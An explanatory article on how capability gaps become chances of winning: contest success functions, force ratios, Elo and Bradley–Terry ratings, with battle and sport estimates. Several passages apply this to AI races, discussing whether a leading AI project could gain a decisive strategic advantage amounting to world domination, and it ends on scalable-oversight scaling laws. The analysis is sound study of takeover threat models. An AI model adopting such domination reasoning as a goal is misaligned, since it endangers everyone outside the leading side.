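# From capability gap to victory: contest success functions, force ratios and rating models

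## What it means to turn a capability gap into a chance of winning

A capability gap is the amount by which one side in a contest is stronger than the other. Several fields have formal models that use this gap to estimate the stronger side's chance of winning, or simply to predict the winner. The military models go back to the First World War, when the Russian general Mikhail Osipov and the English engineer Frederick Lanchester each published equations for the losses of two armies in battle. Rating systems for chess and other games make similar predictions for players. In economics, such models grew out of the work of Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1967 that firms use up most of a monopoly's profits in the struggle to get it. The models differ, sometimes widely, in how much a small edge helps.

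### Contests, effort and strength

*An Introduction to Contests* (Beviá and Corchón, 2024) defines a contest as a situation in which several agents compete for a prize by spending something costly. Political parties spend on campaigns to win office, litigants pay lawyers to win a stake, drug companies pay for research to win a patent, and states pay for armies to win territory or resources. Unlike a market, where people exchange things they already own, a contest determines who will own the prize. The losers do not get back what they spent. In the standard model, each side's payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of what it spent.

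Economists call what a side spends on a contest its effort, whether it spends money, time or labour. A football club that buys a better striker has raised its effort, even if its players try no harder. A contest success function is a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from the efforts of all sides. A side's chance rises with its own effort and falls with its rival's. The chances normally add up to one, but they add up to less if the contest can end in a draw.

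*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) treats effort in war as military capacity on the battlefield, which each side produces from soldiers, weapons and everything that goes into them. A side's strength is a single number that combines how much it has with how well it uses it. An army of 1,000 soldiers, each 20% more effective than an enemy soldier, might have a strength of 1,200, but models disagree on whether quantity and quality simply multiply. In Lanchester's square law, quantity counts for more. A single number also can't fully describe a side that does well against one kind of opponent and badly against another.

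### Differences, ratios and leads in time

Suppose one side has a strength of 60 and the other 50. The difference is 10 and the ratio is 1.2. If both strengths double, the ratio stays at 1.2 but the difference rises to 20. If both instead increase by 1,000, the difference stays at 10 but the ratio falls below 1.01. Whether either change affects the stronger side's chance of winning depends on the contest. Jia and colleagues describe one family of contest success functions in which only the ratio of the efforts matters (the ratio form) and others in which only the difference matters (the difference form). A modeller who chooses between these forms is therefore making an assumption about whether doubling both armies changes each side's chance of winning.

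People who write about technology usually state the gap in a third way, as a lead in time, meaning how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Converting a lead into a ratio requires the growth rate. A one-year lead makes a side 1.03 times as strong as its rival if strength grows by 3% a year, and twice as strong if strength doubles every year. A 10% edge in strength equals a lead of a little over three years at the slower rate and about seven weeks at the faster one.

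Confusing these units can invalidate an argument. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one AI project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world even if progress came gradually and across many projects. Kokotajlo withdrew a key step in a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because it confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. The post uses the analogy of two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds ahead of the other. The distance between them grows, but the lead stays at three seconds.

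The leader does worse if most progress is public. Suppose a project is 300 ideas ahead. That is a three-year lead if its rival gains 100 ideas a year, but less than four months if the rival gains 1,000 a year, mostly from discoveries open to everyone. The leader can therefore lose most of its lead, measured in time, even while adding a few private ideas.

### The win-probability curve

A win-probability curve plots the stronger side's chance of winning against the size of the capability gap. In a contest that favours neither side, the curve passes through 50% where the gap is zero and climbs towards 100% as the gap widens. If the contest favours one side, such as a defender behind fortifications, the curve shifts, and an attacker of equal strength has less than an even chance. The slope near the middle determines how much a small advantage matters, from almost nothing on a flat curve to enough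 to decide the contest on a steep one.

How much a capability gap raises the chance of winning depends largely on luck. Suppose two javelin throwers average 81 and 80 metres and get one throw each, with throws that scatter around the average in a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the one-metre gap lets the better thrower win practically every time. If it is half a metre, the better thrower wins about 92% of the time, and if it is five metres, about 56%.

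Jia and colleagues show that several of the standard contest success functions can be derived from the same model, in which each side's performance depends on its effort and a random disturbance, and the better performance wins. In the ratio form, the influence of chance depends on the decisiveness exponent, the power to which the formula raises both efforts. As the exponent approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference. The side with the larger effort becomes certain to win, however small its lead, as the exponent grows without limit. Economists call this second limit an all-pay auction, because the highest bidder wins the prize but every bidder pays.

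Two curves can give similar chances of winning when the capability gap is large and still differ a great deal when the sides are close. A grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess under nearly any model, so the result of that game is little help in predicting one between two grandmasters of slightly different strength. Likewise, a rout by an army with vastly better weapons is compatible with both a steep curve and a fairly flat one. Distinguishing between them requires evidence from contests between near-equals.

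### What counts as winning

The vertical axis can show the chance of winning either an engagement or a war. An engagement is a single battle, game or trial. A war consists of many engagements and usually ends when one side gives up or both sides settle, which can happen while the loser is still able to fight. Pyrrhus of Epirus beat the Romans at Heraclea and Asculum but still lost the war. A curve that fits battles may therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the chance of winning a war.

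A decisive strategic advantage requires much more than victory in a war. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 definition requires a side to have "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma's 2026 RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). The side must be able to overcome everyone else, possibly acting together, so it could be well ahead of its nearest rival and still fall short. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A newer version of the entry adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant side may also have to be safe from attack. Some definitions also require the advantage to last. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the holder must be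 able to get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

All of these definitions describe an ability, which may not lead to victory. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck. If an attempt at domination can fail by chance, then "sufficient" in Bostrom's definition has to mean "sufficient to succeed with some probability", which he does not specify. A side with a 90% chance of success and a side with a 99.9% chance could both meet the definition, but the first would fail one time in ten, and its opponents would then have strong reason to retaliate.

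The number that a contest success function produces can also be interpreted in two ways, according to Beviá and Corchón. A value of 0.6 means a 60% chance of winning the whole prize if the prize is indivisible, or a 60% share of it if it is divisible. Suppose a firm with a value of 0.6 spends 20 million on a contest for a market worth 100 million. If the market is indivisible, the firm ends up either 80 million ahead or 20 million behind, with an average gain of 40 million. If the market is divisible, the firm gains 40 million for certain.

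For a side that cares only about the average outcome, a 60% share of the prize is worth the same as a 60% chance of winning all of it. Economists who study contests mostly treat the two as interchangeable, except in some contests that unfold over time, in which a contestant can go bankrupt and drop out. The difference matters a good deal when the contestants are states. A country with 60% of the world's output is in a comfortable position, while a country with a 60% chance of ruling the world also has a 40% chance of being ruled, even though the formula gives the same number for both.

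### Why the question arises for AI

Many arguments about competition in AI, especially between the United States and China, depend on whether the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage. In a prominent example, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), calls it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI systems begin to improve AI very rapidly. This claim combines an assumption about growth with one about the win-probability curve. The first is that a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, so that a short lead becomes a large gap in capability. The second is that a gap of that size gives victory. The slower the growth someone expects, the steeper the curve must be for a lead of a few months to be decisive, because the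 capability gap will be smaller.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the second part. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) They number the levels of AI capability 1, 2, 3 and so on, and say that advocates of a race seem to imagine some level that dominates every weaker one, including the level just below it. They think it more plausible that no single step does this, and that domination might take something like level 30 against level 15. They don't measure the curve, and the levels are only an illustration, but they identify the disagreement between the two camps, which is over how large a gap domination requires.

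Kokotajlo is unusual in having put numbers on how a capability gap affects the chance of winning. The 2019 essay applies chess's Elo scale, on which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, to states at war. It puts Germany in 1939 about 400 points above Poland, and the Axis powers in 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them roughly a 15% chance. Kokotajlo argues that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. If AI speeds up history by a factor of 10, a lead of three years should then be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, or about four months if the factor is 100. Kokotajlo's later retraction concerned whether a project could keep such a lead, and did not withdraw the claim that the lead would be enough.

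The ratings are guesses, as the essay more or less admits, and nobody can rerun 1941 to check them. The historical examples also involve very large capability gaps. In one, iron-hulled steamships replaced wooden fleets, and Kokotajlo says a single new ship could have beaten a whole fleet of old ones. This is good evidence that a huge gap wins, but very weak evidence about the effect of a gap of a few per cent.

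Sytsma complains that debates about leads in AGI often rest on competing intuitions, and that discussion of a decisive strategic advantage has stayed largely qualitative. The RAND model deals mainly with economic growth. In some of its simulations, diffusion and other balancing forces erode an early lead. In others, even a modest lead compounds into extreme economic dominance, which the study tracks with a threshold of a 100-fold income gap. An income gap describes how a divisible prize is shared, which is a separate matter from how far a richer bloc could force its will on a poorer one. The study also distinguishes the capacity for dominance from the intent to exercise it.

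Better AI may not make a side stronger, and any gain need not be proportional, so a 10% better model need not make an army 10% stronger. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a chain from superior AI to a specific competitive advantage to victory, which can break at any link. Drawing on examples that include chess, athletics and cybersecurity, Lohn concludes that an advantage from AI can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive, and that the lead in AI may be too small and brief to provide many decisive advantages.

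### The 10% case

One way to compare the models is to apply them all to the same small gap. In the 10% case, one side has 10% more strength, numbers or resources than the other, say 110 against 100, and the two are otherwise equal. It matters which quantity is larger, because some models treat having more soldiers differently from having better ones. The gap is small enough that each side could sincerely believe it is the stronger. The models put the stronger side's chance of winning anywhere from 50% to 100%.

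## Contest success functions: ratio and difference forms

The contest success function that economists use most is the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock introduced to study lobbying and similar struggles. If two sides make efforts C1 and C2, the first side's chance of winning is

p1 = C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

where m is the decisiveness exponent. The formula is easier to use as odds, because the odds of winning are the ratio of the efforts raised to the power m. A side with twice its rival's effort has odds of 2 to 1 if m is 1, 4 to 1 if m is 2, and 32 to 1 if m is 5.

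| Decisiveness exponent (m) | Chance of winning with 10% more effort | Chance of winning with twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 5 | 62% | 97% |
| 20 | 87% | over 99.99% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% |

A side with 10% more effort gains little unless m is high. For a 99% chance of winning, m would have to be about 48. Near equality, each extra 1% of effort adds roughly m/4 percentage points to the chance of winning. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989) places Lanchester's equations of combat at the limit of infinite m, because under those equations the larger force, adjusted for effectiveness, is certain to win.

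Theorists often assume that m is at most 1 because, as Jia and colleagues explain, a low exponent ensures that the model has an equilibrium in which neither side needs to randomise its effort. The low exponents common in theoretical work are therefore not evidence that small advantages matter little.

### The difference form

As an alternative, Hirshleifer proposed a difference form:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C2 − C1)))

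Here exp is the exponential function, and k corresponds to m in the ratio form. The curve is the logistic curve of statistics, and chess's Elo system uses it with ratings in place of efforts. If k is 0.04, a side 50 units ahead wins 88% of the time, whether the efforts are 100 against 50 or 1,000 against 950. Under the ratio form with m at 1, the stronger side wins 67% of the time at 100 against 50 and also at 1,000 against 500, but only 51% at 1,000 against 950.

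Under the difference form, the stronger side's chance of winning with a 10% advantage depends on the size of the forces. With k still at 0.04, it is 51% at 11 against 10, 60% at 110 against 100, and 98% at 1,100 against 1,000. The value of k also depends on the unit of effort, so a modeller who switches from counting soldiers to counting battalions has to change k, but would not have to change the ratio form's exponent m.

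This dependence on absolute numbers looks wrong for armies. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, quote a later paper in which Hirshleifer objects that 1,000 soldiers against 999 would have the same odds as 3 against 2, although any reasonable amount of randomness should give the weaker side a better chance in the larger battle. The ratio form is also open to doubt. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, points out that 2,000 fighters may beat 1,000 more reliably than 2 beat 1, if large groups make better use of their numbers.

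Hirshleifer thought the ratio form fits a uniform battlefield where both sides are fully informed and weapons never lose their effect. He thought the difference form fits a war with refuges, poor information and victors who tire or lose focus, so that the loser keeps something. He also wanted the curve of success against an army's own strength to be steepest where the sides are equal, because he thought an army gains most by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. The difference form always meets this condition. Under the ratio form, with m = 3 and an enemy strength of 100, the curve is steepest at about 79. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the steepest point moves towards equality as m rises (at m = 20 it is above 99), and the curve is always steepest at equality if the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the force ratio.

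If both sides grow in proportion, their odds stay the same under the ratio form, while the leader's odds improve under the difference form. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, build functions for particular kinds of attack and find that growth on both sides can help the attacker at first and the defender later. In one, an attacker and a defender search independently for a system's 10 software flaws, and the attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender missed. If each finds one flaw, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. The number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 at nine each and zero at ten. Their model of an invasion gives the same pattern, because attackers can exploit gaps in a thin line until the defender has enough troops to fill it. They expect such effects to become more important as AI and robotics make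 it cheap to multiply software tools and drones.

### Peace and submission

Hirshleifer objects to the ratio form mainly because it rules out both peace and surrender. Suppose each side chooses the effort that maximises its expected winnings minus its costs, with no limit on its budget. A pair of efforts is an equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing only its own effort.

Under the ratio form, peace is never an equilibrium. If neither side spends anything, they split the prize equally, but either could take all of it by spending a single cent. Surrender by one side is not an equilibrium either. If one side spends nothing, the other wins everything with any positive effort, so it keeps cutting its spending towards zero. The side that surrendered could then win by spending a little. These results don't fit the fact that countries sometimes live in peace and some surrender without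 a fight.

The difference form removes the jump from half the prize to all of it. In Hirshleifer's first example, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side. If both sides start at peace, one side's first unit of effort raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 1 and costs 1. Later units add less than they cost, so neither side gains by arming, and each keeps half the prize, worth 50.

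In the second example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is again 0.04. The side that values the prize more spends about 66 units and gets a share of 0.933, for a net gain of about 307. The other side spends nothing and keeps the remaining 0.067, worth 6.7. If it matched its rival's 66 units, it would get half of a prize worth 100, for a net loss of about 16. A unit of effort is equally effective for both sides, so the side that gives up is weaker only in that it values the prize less.

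A drawback of the difference form is that when both sides value the prize highly and about equally, no fixed pair of efforts is an equilibrium, so each side has to randomise. Jia and colleagues say economists use it less than the ratio form because it lacks such equilibria. Hirshleifer's objection to the ratio form rests on what happens when a side makes no effort. It matters for the choice between arming and not arming, but has little bearing on two armed states of nearly equal strength.

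### Axioms

In 1996 the economist Stergios Skaperdas worked out which basic properties, or axioms, lead to each form. Skaperdas began with five:

- The chances of winning are never negative and add up to one.
- More effort raises a contestant's own chance and lowers the chances of its rivals.
- Only efforts count, so two contestants who swap efforts also swap chances.
- If some contestants drop out, the others' chances stay in the same proportion.
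- The efforts of those who are not taking part make no difference.

Suppose three contestants have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the third withdraws, the chances of the other two stay in the ratio 50 to 30, so they become 62.5% and 37.5%.

Any function with all five properties converts each contestant's effort into a score and divides that score by the total of all scores. One more axiom determines the form. The function takes the ratio form if multiplying every effort by the same number leaves the chances of winning unchanged, and Hirshleifer's difference form if adding the same amount to every effort does. Neither axiom fixes the value of m or k, so they don't determine how much a small advantage in effort raises the chance of winning.

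Derek Clark and Christian Riis later dropped the assumption that only efforts count, so a modeller can give one side a built-in advantage by multiplying its score. If the defender's score is tripled, an attacker who makes the same effort wins 25% of the time. To reach even odds, the attacker needs three times the defender's effort if m is 1, but only 1.73 times if m is 2.

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages object to the rule about dropouts. Under this rule, a contestant with no chance in the full contest has no chance in a duel with any of the others either. A football team with no hope of winning the league can still beat other teams. Their replacement axiom links the two kinds of contest differently: the logarithm of the odds in a duel equals the difference between the two contestants' chances in the full contest. For two sides, they arrive at

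p1 = 1/2 + 1/2 [h(C1) − h(C2)]

with the result capped at 0 and 1. The function h converts effort into what they call impact, and can be any function that rises with effort. A side that is far enough ahead is certain to win, which is impossible under the logistic curve.

If h is a logarithm, this function also avoids the objection about 1,000 soldiers against 999, because doubling both efforts no longer changes the odds. With h equal to the natural logarithm of effort, a side with 10% more effort than its rival has a 55% chance of winning, almost exactly as in the ratio form with m at 2. The two forms diverge as the gap widens, and a side with 2.72 times its rival's effort is certain to win under this function but has an 88% chance under the ratio form.

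The replacement axiom also has an odd consequence. Suppose one contestant in a field of three has a 98% chance of winning and the others have 1% each. Under the axiom, the favourite would win a duel against either of them less than 73% of the time. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages consider a similar case, in which a weak contestant's chance in a duel looks unrealistically high. They reply that a contestant that weak would have no chance in the full contest, so the axiom would not apply.

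Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with luck*, keeps the rule about dropouts and weakens the axiom about multiplying efforts. Only the part of a score that comes from effort has to scale in proportion. Each contestant can then also have a fixed amount of luck, which the formula adds to its score:

p1 = (b1 + a1 C1^m) / (b1 + a1 C1^m + b2 + a2 C2^m)

The terms b1 and b2 represent the two sides' luck, and a1 and a2 are the weights that Clark and Riis allowed. With equal weights, m at 1 and efforts of 110 against 100, adding luck of 100 to each side lowers the stronger side's chance of winning from 52.4% to 51.2%. With the same luck but efforts of 1,100 against 1,000, the chance is 52.2%, because luck matters less as efforts grow.

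The luck term also answers Hirshleifer's objection that the ratio form excludes peace. The ratio form does so only because a side that spends nothing gets nothing when its rival spends anything. If each side has luck of 25, m is 1 and the prize is worth 100, the first unit of effort gains a side exactly what it costs, as in Hirshleifer's example, so peace is an equilibrium.

Yu also shows that, without luck or built-in advantages, contestants cannot gain by pooling their efforts if the exponent m is at most 1, and cannot gain by splitting up if m is at least 1. Suppose three contestants have 100 units each. Two of them have a combined 67% chance of winning if they compete separately. If they merge, their chance rises to 80% when m is 2, but falls to 59% when m is 0.5. So when m is high enough for a small edge to count heavily, weaker contestants also have a strong reason to unite against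 the leader.

### Where the luck comes from

The same formulas also follow from the model in which the better performance wins. Jia and colleagues explain that the form depends on how luck combines with effort. If luck adds to effort, as a gust of wind adds a metre to a javelin throw, the difference between the efforts determines the odds. Normally distributed luck produces the probit curve, while luck that follows the extreme value distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, produces Hirshleifer's logistic.

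If luck multiplies effort, as when a storm sinks a fifth of a fleet whatever its size, the odds depend on the ratio of efforts. Hao Jia showed in 2008 that an inverse exponential distribution of such luck yields exactly the ratio form. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithm of effort.

In this model, when m is 1, luck typically multiplies or divides a side's performance by about 3.6 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The factor falls to 1.3 when m is 5 and to less than 1.07 when m is 20. A 10% advantage is therefore smaller than the typical effect of luck when m is 1 or 5, but larger when m is 20.

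An exponent of exactly 1 arises naturally in research contests. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which firms pay for experiments, each experiment yields an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea wins the patent. Every experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that runs 110 experiments against a rival's 100 wins 110 times out of 210, or about 52% of the time. This assumes that both firms' experiments are equally good. A firm whose researchers typically have better ideas could win much more often than its share of the experiments would suggest.

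The rule for picking the winner can also make the curve steep or flat. Jia and colleagues discuss a model of a trial in which both sides gather evidence and a judge uses it to estimate the probability of guilt. If the judge convicts at random with that probability, slightly stronger evidence helps only slightly. If the judge convicts whenever the probability exceeds a fixed threshold, and both sides know the threshold and the judge's initial opinion, a tiny difference in evidence can decide the case with certainty. If the two sides do not know the judge's initial opinion, the smooth curve returns, because the outcome can look random to them even though the judge follows a strict rule.

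### Estimates from battles, sport and the laboratory

Few researchers have tried to measure m. Hwang estimated it from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 188 observations from the Second World War, adjusting for differences between armies and, in the older data, between wars. The estimates were 0.70 for the seventeenth century and 3.42 for the Second World War. A side 10% stronger than its enemy would win 52% of the time with the first exponent and 58% with the second. A side twice as strong would win 62% and 91% of the time.

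Hwang reads the higher figure as evidence that being even slightly stronger was a tremendous advantage in the Second World War. That conclusion is too strong, since a 58% chance is only a little better than a coin toss. Even at the top of the estimate's 95% confidence interval, where m is about 4.7, a side with a 10% edge would win only 61% of battles.

The two figures are also hard to compare. The older data are counts of soldiers, while the Second World War data are ratios of combat power. A headcount leaves out training, weapons and position, and a poor measure of strength makes the estimated curve too flat. Some of the apparent rise in m may therefore come from better measurement.

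Hwang also used the seventeenth-century battles to compare the two forms. The ratio form correctly predicted 67.6% of results and the difference form 65.4%, but the recorded results are about 300,000 times as probable under the fitted ratio form as under the fitted difference form. Hwang then fitted a more general formula with a parameter that is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The estimate was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, so the data are consistent with the ratio form and very hard to reconcile with the difference form. Hwang calls this conclusion tentative, and could not repeat the test on the Second World War because those data contain only ratios.

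Battles are difficult evidence for other reasons too. Jia and colleagues point out that researchers cannot observe effort directly and must use substitutes such as troop numbers or casualties, which leave out morale, intelligence and logistics. Effort can also depend on how the contest is going. A general who expects to lose may retreat before the battle starts, or fight only where the ground makes up for a lack of numbers, so the surviving records make numbers look less important than they are.

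Sport offers better data but has a similar problem. A basketball team that is far ahead rests its best players, and a team with no hope of reaching the playoffs may stop trying. Jia therefore excluded some National Basketball Association games when he used them to estimate contest success functions. He removed every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, and all regular-season games after March 31. Hal Stern compared the logistic and probit curves on the 1986 season of baseball's National League and found that they fitted almost equally well. Psychologists who compared them on experimental data reached opposite conclusions about which was better. William Batchelder wrote in a 1983 survey that telling the two apart would take an unrealistic amount of data.

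Effort can be measured in laboratory contests because participants spend money that the experimenter can count. However, the experimenter normally chooses the contest success function in advance, so researchers can learn from these experiments how people behave under a given formula, but not which formula governs wars or markets. For example, T. K. Ahn and colleagues set m at 1 and found that people contributed less in a group than when they competed alone.

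The steepness of the curve is easier to measure than its exact shape, but measuring it still takes many contests. A side that is 10% stronger wins 52% of the time if m is 1 and 62% if m is 5. Telling these two values of m apart reliably would take more than 200 independent contests between sides whose strengths are known to differ by exactly 10%.

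## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

A contest success function uses the two sides' efforts to predict who will win. A rating system instead infers how strong the players are from the results of past games. This makes ratings useful when effort can't be observed, but it also gives "strength" a different meaning.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied the simplest rating model in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it again in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a positive number as its strength. If the strengths are s1 and s2, the first player's chance of winning is

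p1 = s1 / (s1 + s2)

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to its strength. A player with 300 tickets beats one with 100 tickets three times out of four.

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the system that chess players use. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960, and the world federation, FIDE, in 1970. In its usual modern form, a player rated R1 has an expected score against a player rated R2 of

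p1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((R2 − R1)/400))

The two formulas are the same model on different scales. Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that an Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength. Substituting this into Elo's formula turns 10^((R2 − R1)/400) into s2/s1, and the formula becomes s1/(s1 + s2). Bradley–Terry is the ratio form with strength in place of effort and m equal to 1, and Elo is the difference form with ratings in place of efforts and k equal to about 0.0058. The base 10 and the scale factor 400 are conventions.

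| Gap in Elo points | Ratio of strengths | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |

A side that is 10% stronger is about 16.6 Elo points ahead. This is true by definition, because the model measures strength by the odds of winning. A 10% advantage in soldiers or money may be worth a different amount. If strength is proportional to a resource raised to the power m, 10% more of that resource is worth about 16.6m points, or 83 points when m is 5.

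### What a rating measures

After each game, the Elo system compares a player's score with the expected score and moves the rating by a fraction of the difference:

new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score)

The constant K determines how fast ratings change. If K is 20, a player who is 200 points ahead gains 4.8 points for a win and drops 15.2 for a loss. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) show in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that this rule is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method in machine learning. Each result moves both ratings in the direction that would have made that result less surprising.

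This calculation does not take into account why a player wins. A rating summarises past results in one game against one pool of opponents, and it may be a poor guide to any other game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports how leading language models of early 2026 fared against one another at several games. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess but eighth of ten at two-player poker, while GPT-5.2 came fourth at chess and first at poker.

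Even the chess ratings mix different abilities. A model lost if it failed four times in a row to give a legal move, and the weakest models often needed more than ten retries to finish a game. Their low ratings reflect trouble keeping track of the board as well as poor strategy.

Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating in a pool changes no prediction. Ratings from two pools that never play each other are therefore not comparable. Kokotajlo's comparison of states with the world of 30 years earlier has this problem, because the two sides never fought each other.

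### Draws

Elo's formula predicts only an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win. An expected score of 75% could mean that the stronger player wins three-quarters of its games and loses the rest, or that it wins half and draws the rest.

Draws can therefore hide part of an advantage. In the 10% case the expected score is 52.4%. If 60% of games are drawn, the stronger player wins only 22.4% of all games and loses 17.6%, which means it wins 56% of the games that have a winner. Anyone who applies Elo points to wars has to decide whether a stalemate counts as half a victory.

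### Large gaps

Elo originally assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, so the difference between two players' performances has a standard deviation of about 283. At a rating gap of 200 points, both the normal curve and the logistic curve in the modern formula give the stronger player an expected score of 76%. But at 800 points, the weaker player's expected score is about 1 in 430 under the normal curve and 1 in 100 under the logistic. In later tests on chess results, weaker players did better than the normal curve predicts, though FIDE still uses Elo's original table.

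Errors in the ratings also make large gaps look less decisive. Suppose a player's measured lead is 400 points, but the true lead is equally likely to be 200 or 600. The player's expected score is then 86%, compared with 91% for a true lead of 400.

Direct evidence is scarce for the largest rating gaps. In *Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Pro's chess rating was 1,325 points above DeepSeek V3.2's, which implies odds of about 2,000 to 1. Each pair of models played only 40 games, far too few to measure such odds. The estimated gap comes largely from the two models' results against models rated between them.

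Such chains of results rely on the strong assumption that odds multiply. If A has odds of 3 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 3 to 1 against C, then A must have odds of 9 to 1 against C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that Elo can go wrong when this assumption fails, even if the players have a clear order. In one version of their example, the best player beats each of two others 55% of the time, but the second player beats the third 95% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, Elo rates the second player about 77 points above the best one, because the second player has the higher total score. Elo then gives the best player a 39% chance of beating the second, when the true chance is 55%.

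Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble and human votes between chatbots. In the main version of the test, they split the games at random into two parts and fitted ratings to each. If the model were right, the ratings from one part would add nothing to predictions made in the other part with its own ratings. They did add something in all eight sets, so the model failed each time. The errors may still be small, because the chess set alone has 11.6 million games, enough to detect a very small error.

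### Players who cannot be put in order

A more basic assumption is that the players can be put in a single order. In rock-paper-scissors they can't, because each choice beats one of the others and loses to the third. Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance in every match, although the winner is certain whenever the two choices differ.

Cycles of this kind, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, also occur in more complicated games. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) attributes cycles in the card game Hearthstone to some types of deck countering others. Bertrand and colleagues describe cycles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where DeepMind trained its program AlphaStar against all its earlier versions to keep training from cycling. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites cases among Go programs and in human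 chess that do not fit a single ranking.

Short records make cycles look more common than they are. If three equally good players each play the others once, chance alone produces a cycle a quarter of the time. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) counts cycles in professional players' head-to-head records, and finds two that involved Maria Sakkari and Aryna Sabalenka before they met in Abu Dhabi in 2021. But 58% of the matches in its test set were between players who had not played each other before, and most tennis rivalries are too short to show whether a cycle is real or due to chance.

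When players beat each other in a cycle, a player's rating depends on who else is in the pool. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 90% of the time, and a near-copy of scissors joins the pool. Rock now has two easy opponents and an average score of 63%, while paper has two hard ones and averages 37%. Rock's rating rises above paper's, although paper still beats rock 90% of the time. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* warns that near-copies can quickly increase Elo's errors.

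One remedy is to give each player more than one number. Bertrand and colleagues study a model with two numbers per player, u and v, in which the logarithm of the first player's odds is

u1 × v2 − u2 × v1

If v is 1 for every player, this is the Elo model. If u and v are instead the coordinates of players spaced evenly around a circle, each player beats the neighbour on one side and loses to the neighbour on the other. Bertrand and colleagues prove that any table of win rates, converted to log odds, is a sum of such patterns, and that at most one of them ranks the players in a single order.

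More flexible models don't always predict better. Tang and colleagues scored several methods by a penalty for wrong predictions, where lower is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.693. On tennis, Elo scored 0.624, a method with several numbers per player scored 0.637, and a method that used only the two players' past record against each other scored 0.682. Elo or one of two close relatives, Glicko and TrueSkill, which also rate each player's skill with a single number, scored best on seven of the eight datasets.

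Hearthstone was the exception. Its data suited the flexible methods because they covered only 27 types of deck, with an average of more than 4,600 games each, whereas the tennis players averaged about 50. With so few games, a method that has to estimate many parameters makes large errors, which can outweigh the benefit of a more realistic model. Elo's success is therefore partly a result of limited data, and is weak evidence that cycles are unimportant.

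### When more ability stops helping

Ratings in one game are also a poor guide to how much a general advantage helps. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) proposes that skill at a particular game depends on general ability in three stages. Below one threshold, a player is too weak for a little more ability to make a difference. Between that threshold and a higher one, the player's rating in the game rises linearly with general ability. Above the higher threshold, the rating stops rising because the player has already mastered the game.

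The researchers tested this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win by answering each of the opponent's moves with the number that brings the two moves' sum to 5. The researchers asked language models to write programs that play the game, and used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, as a rough measure of general ability.

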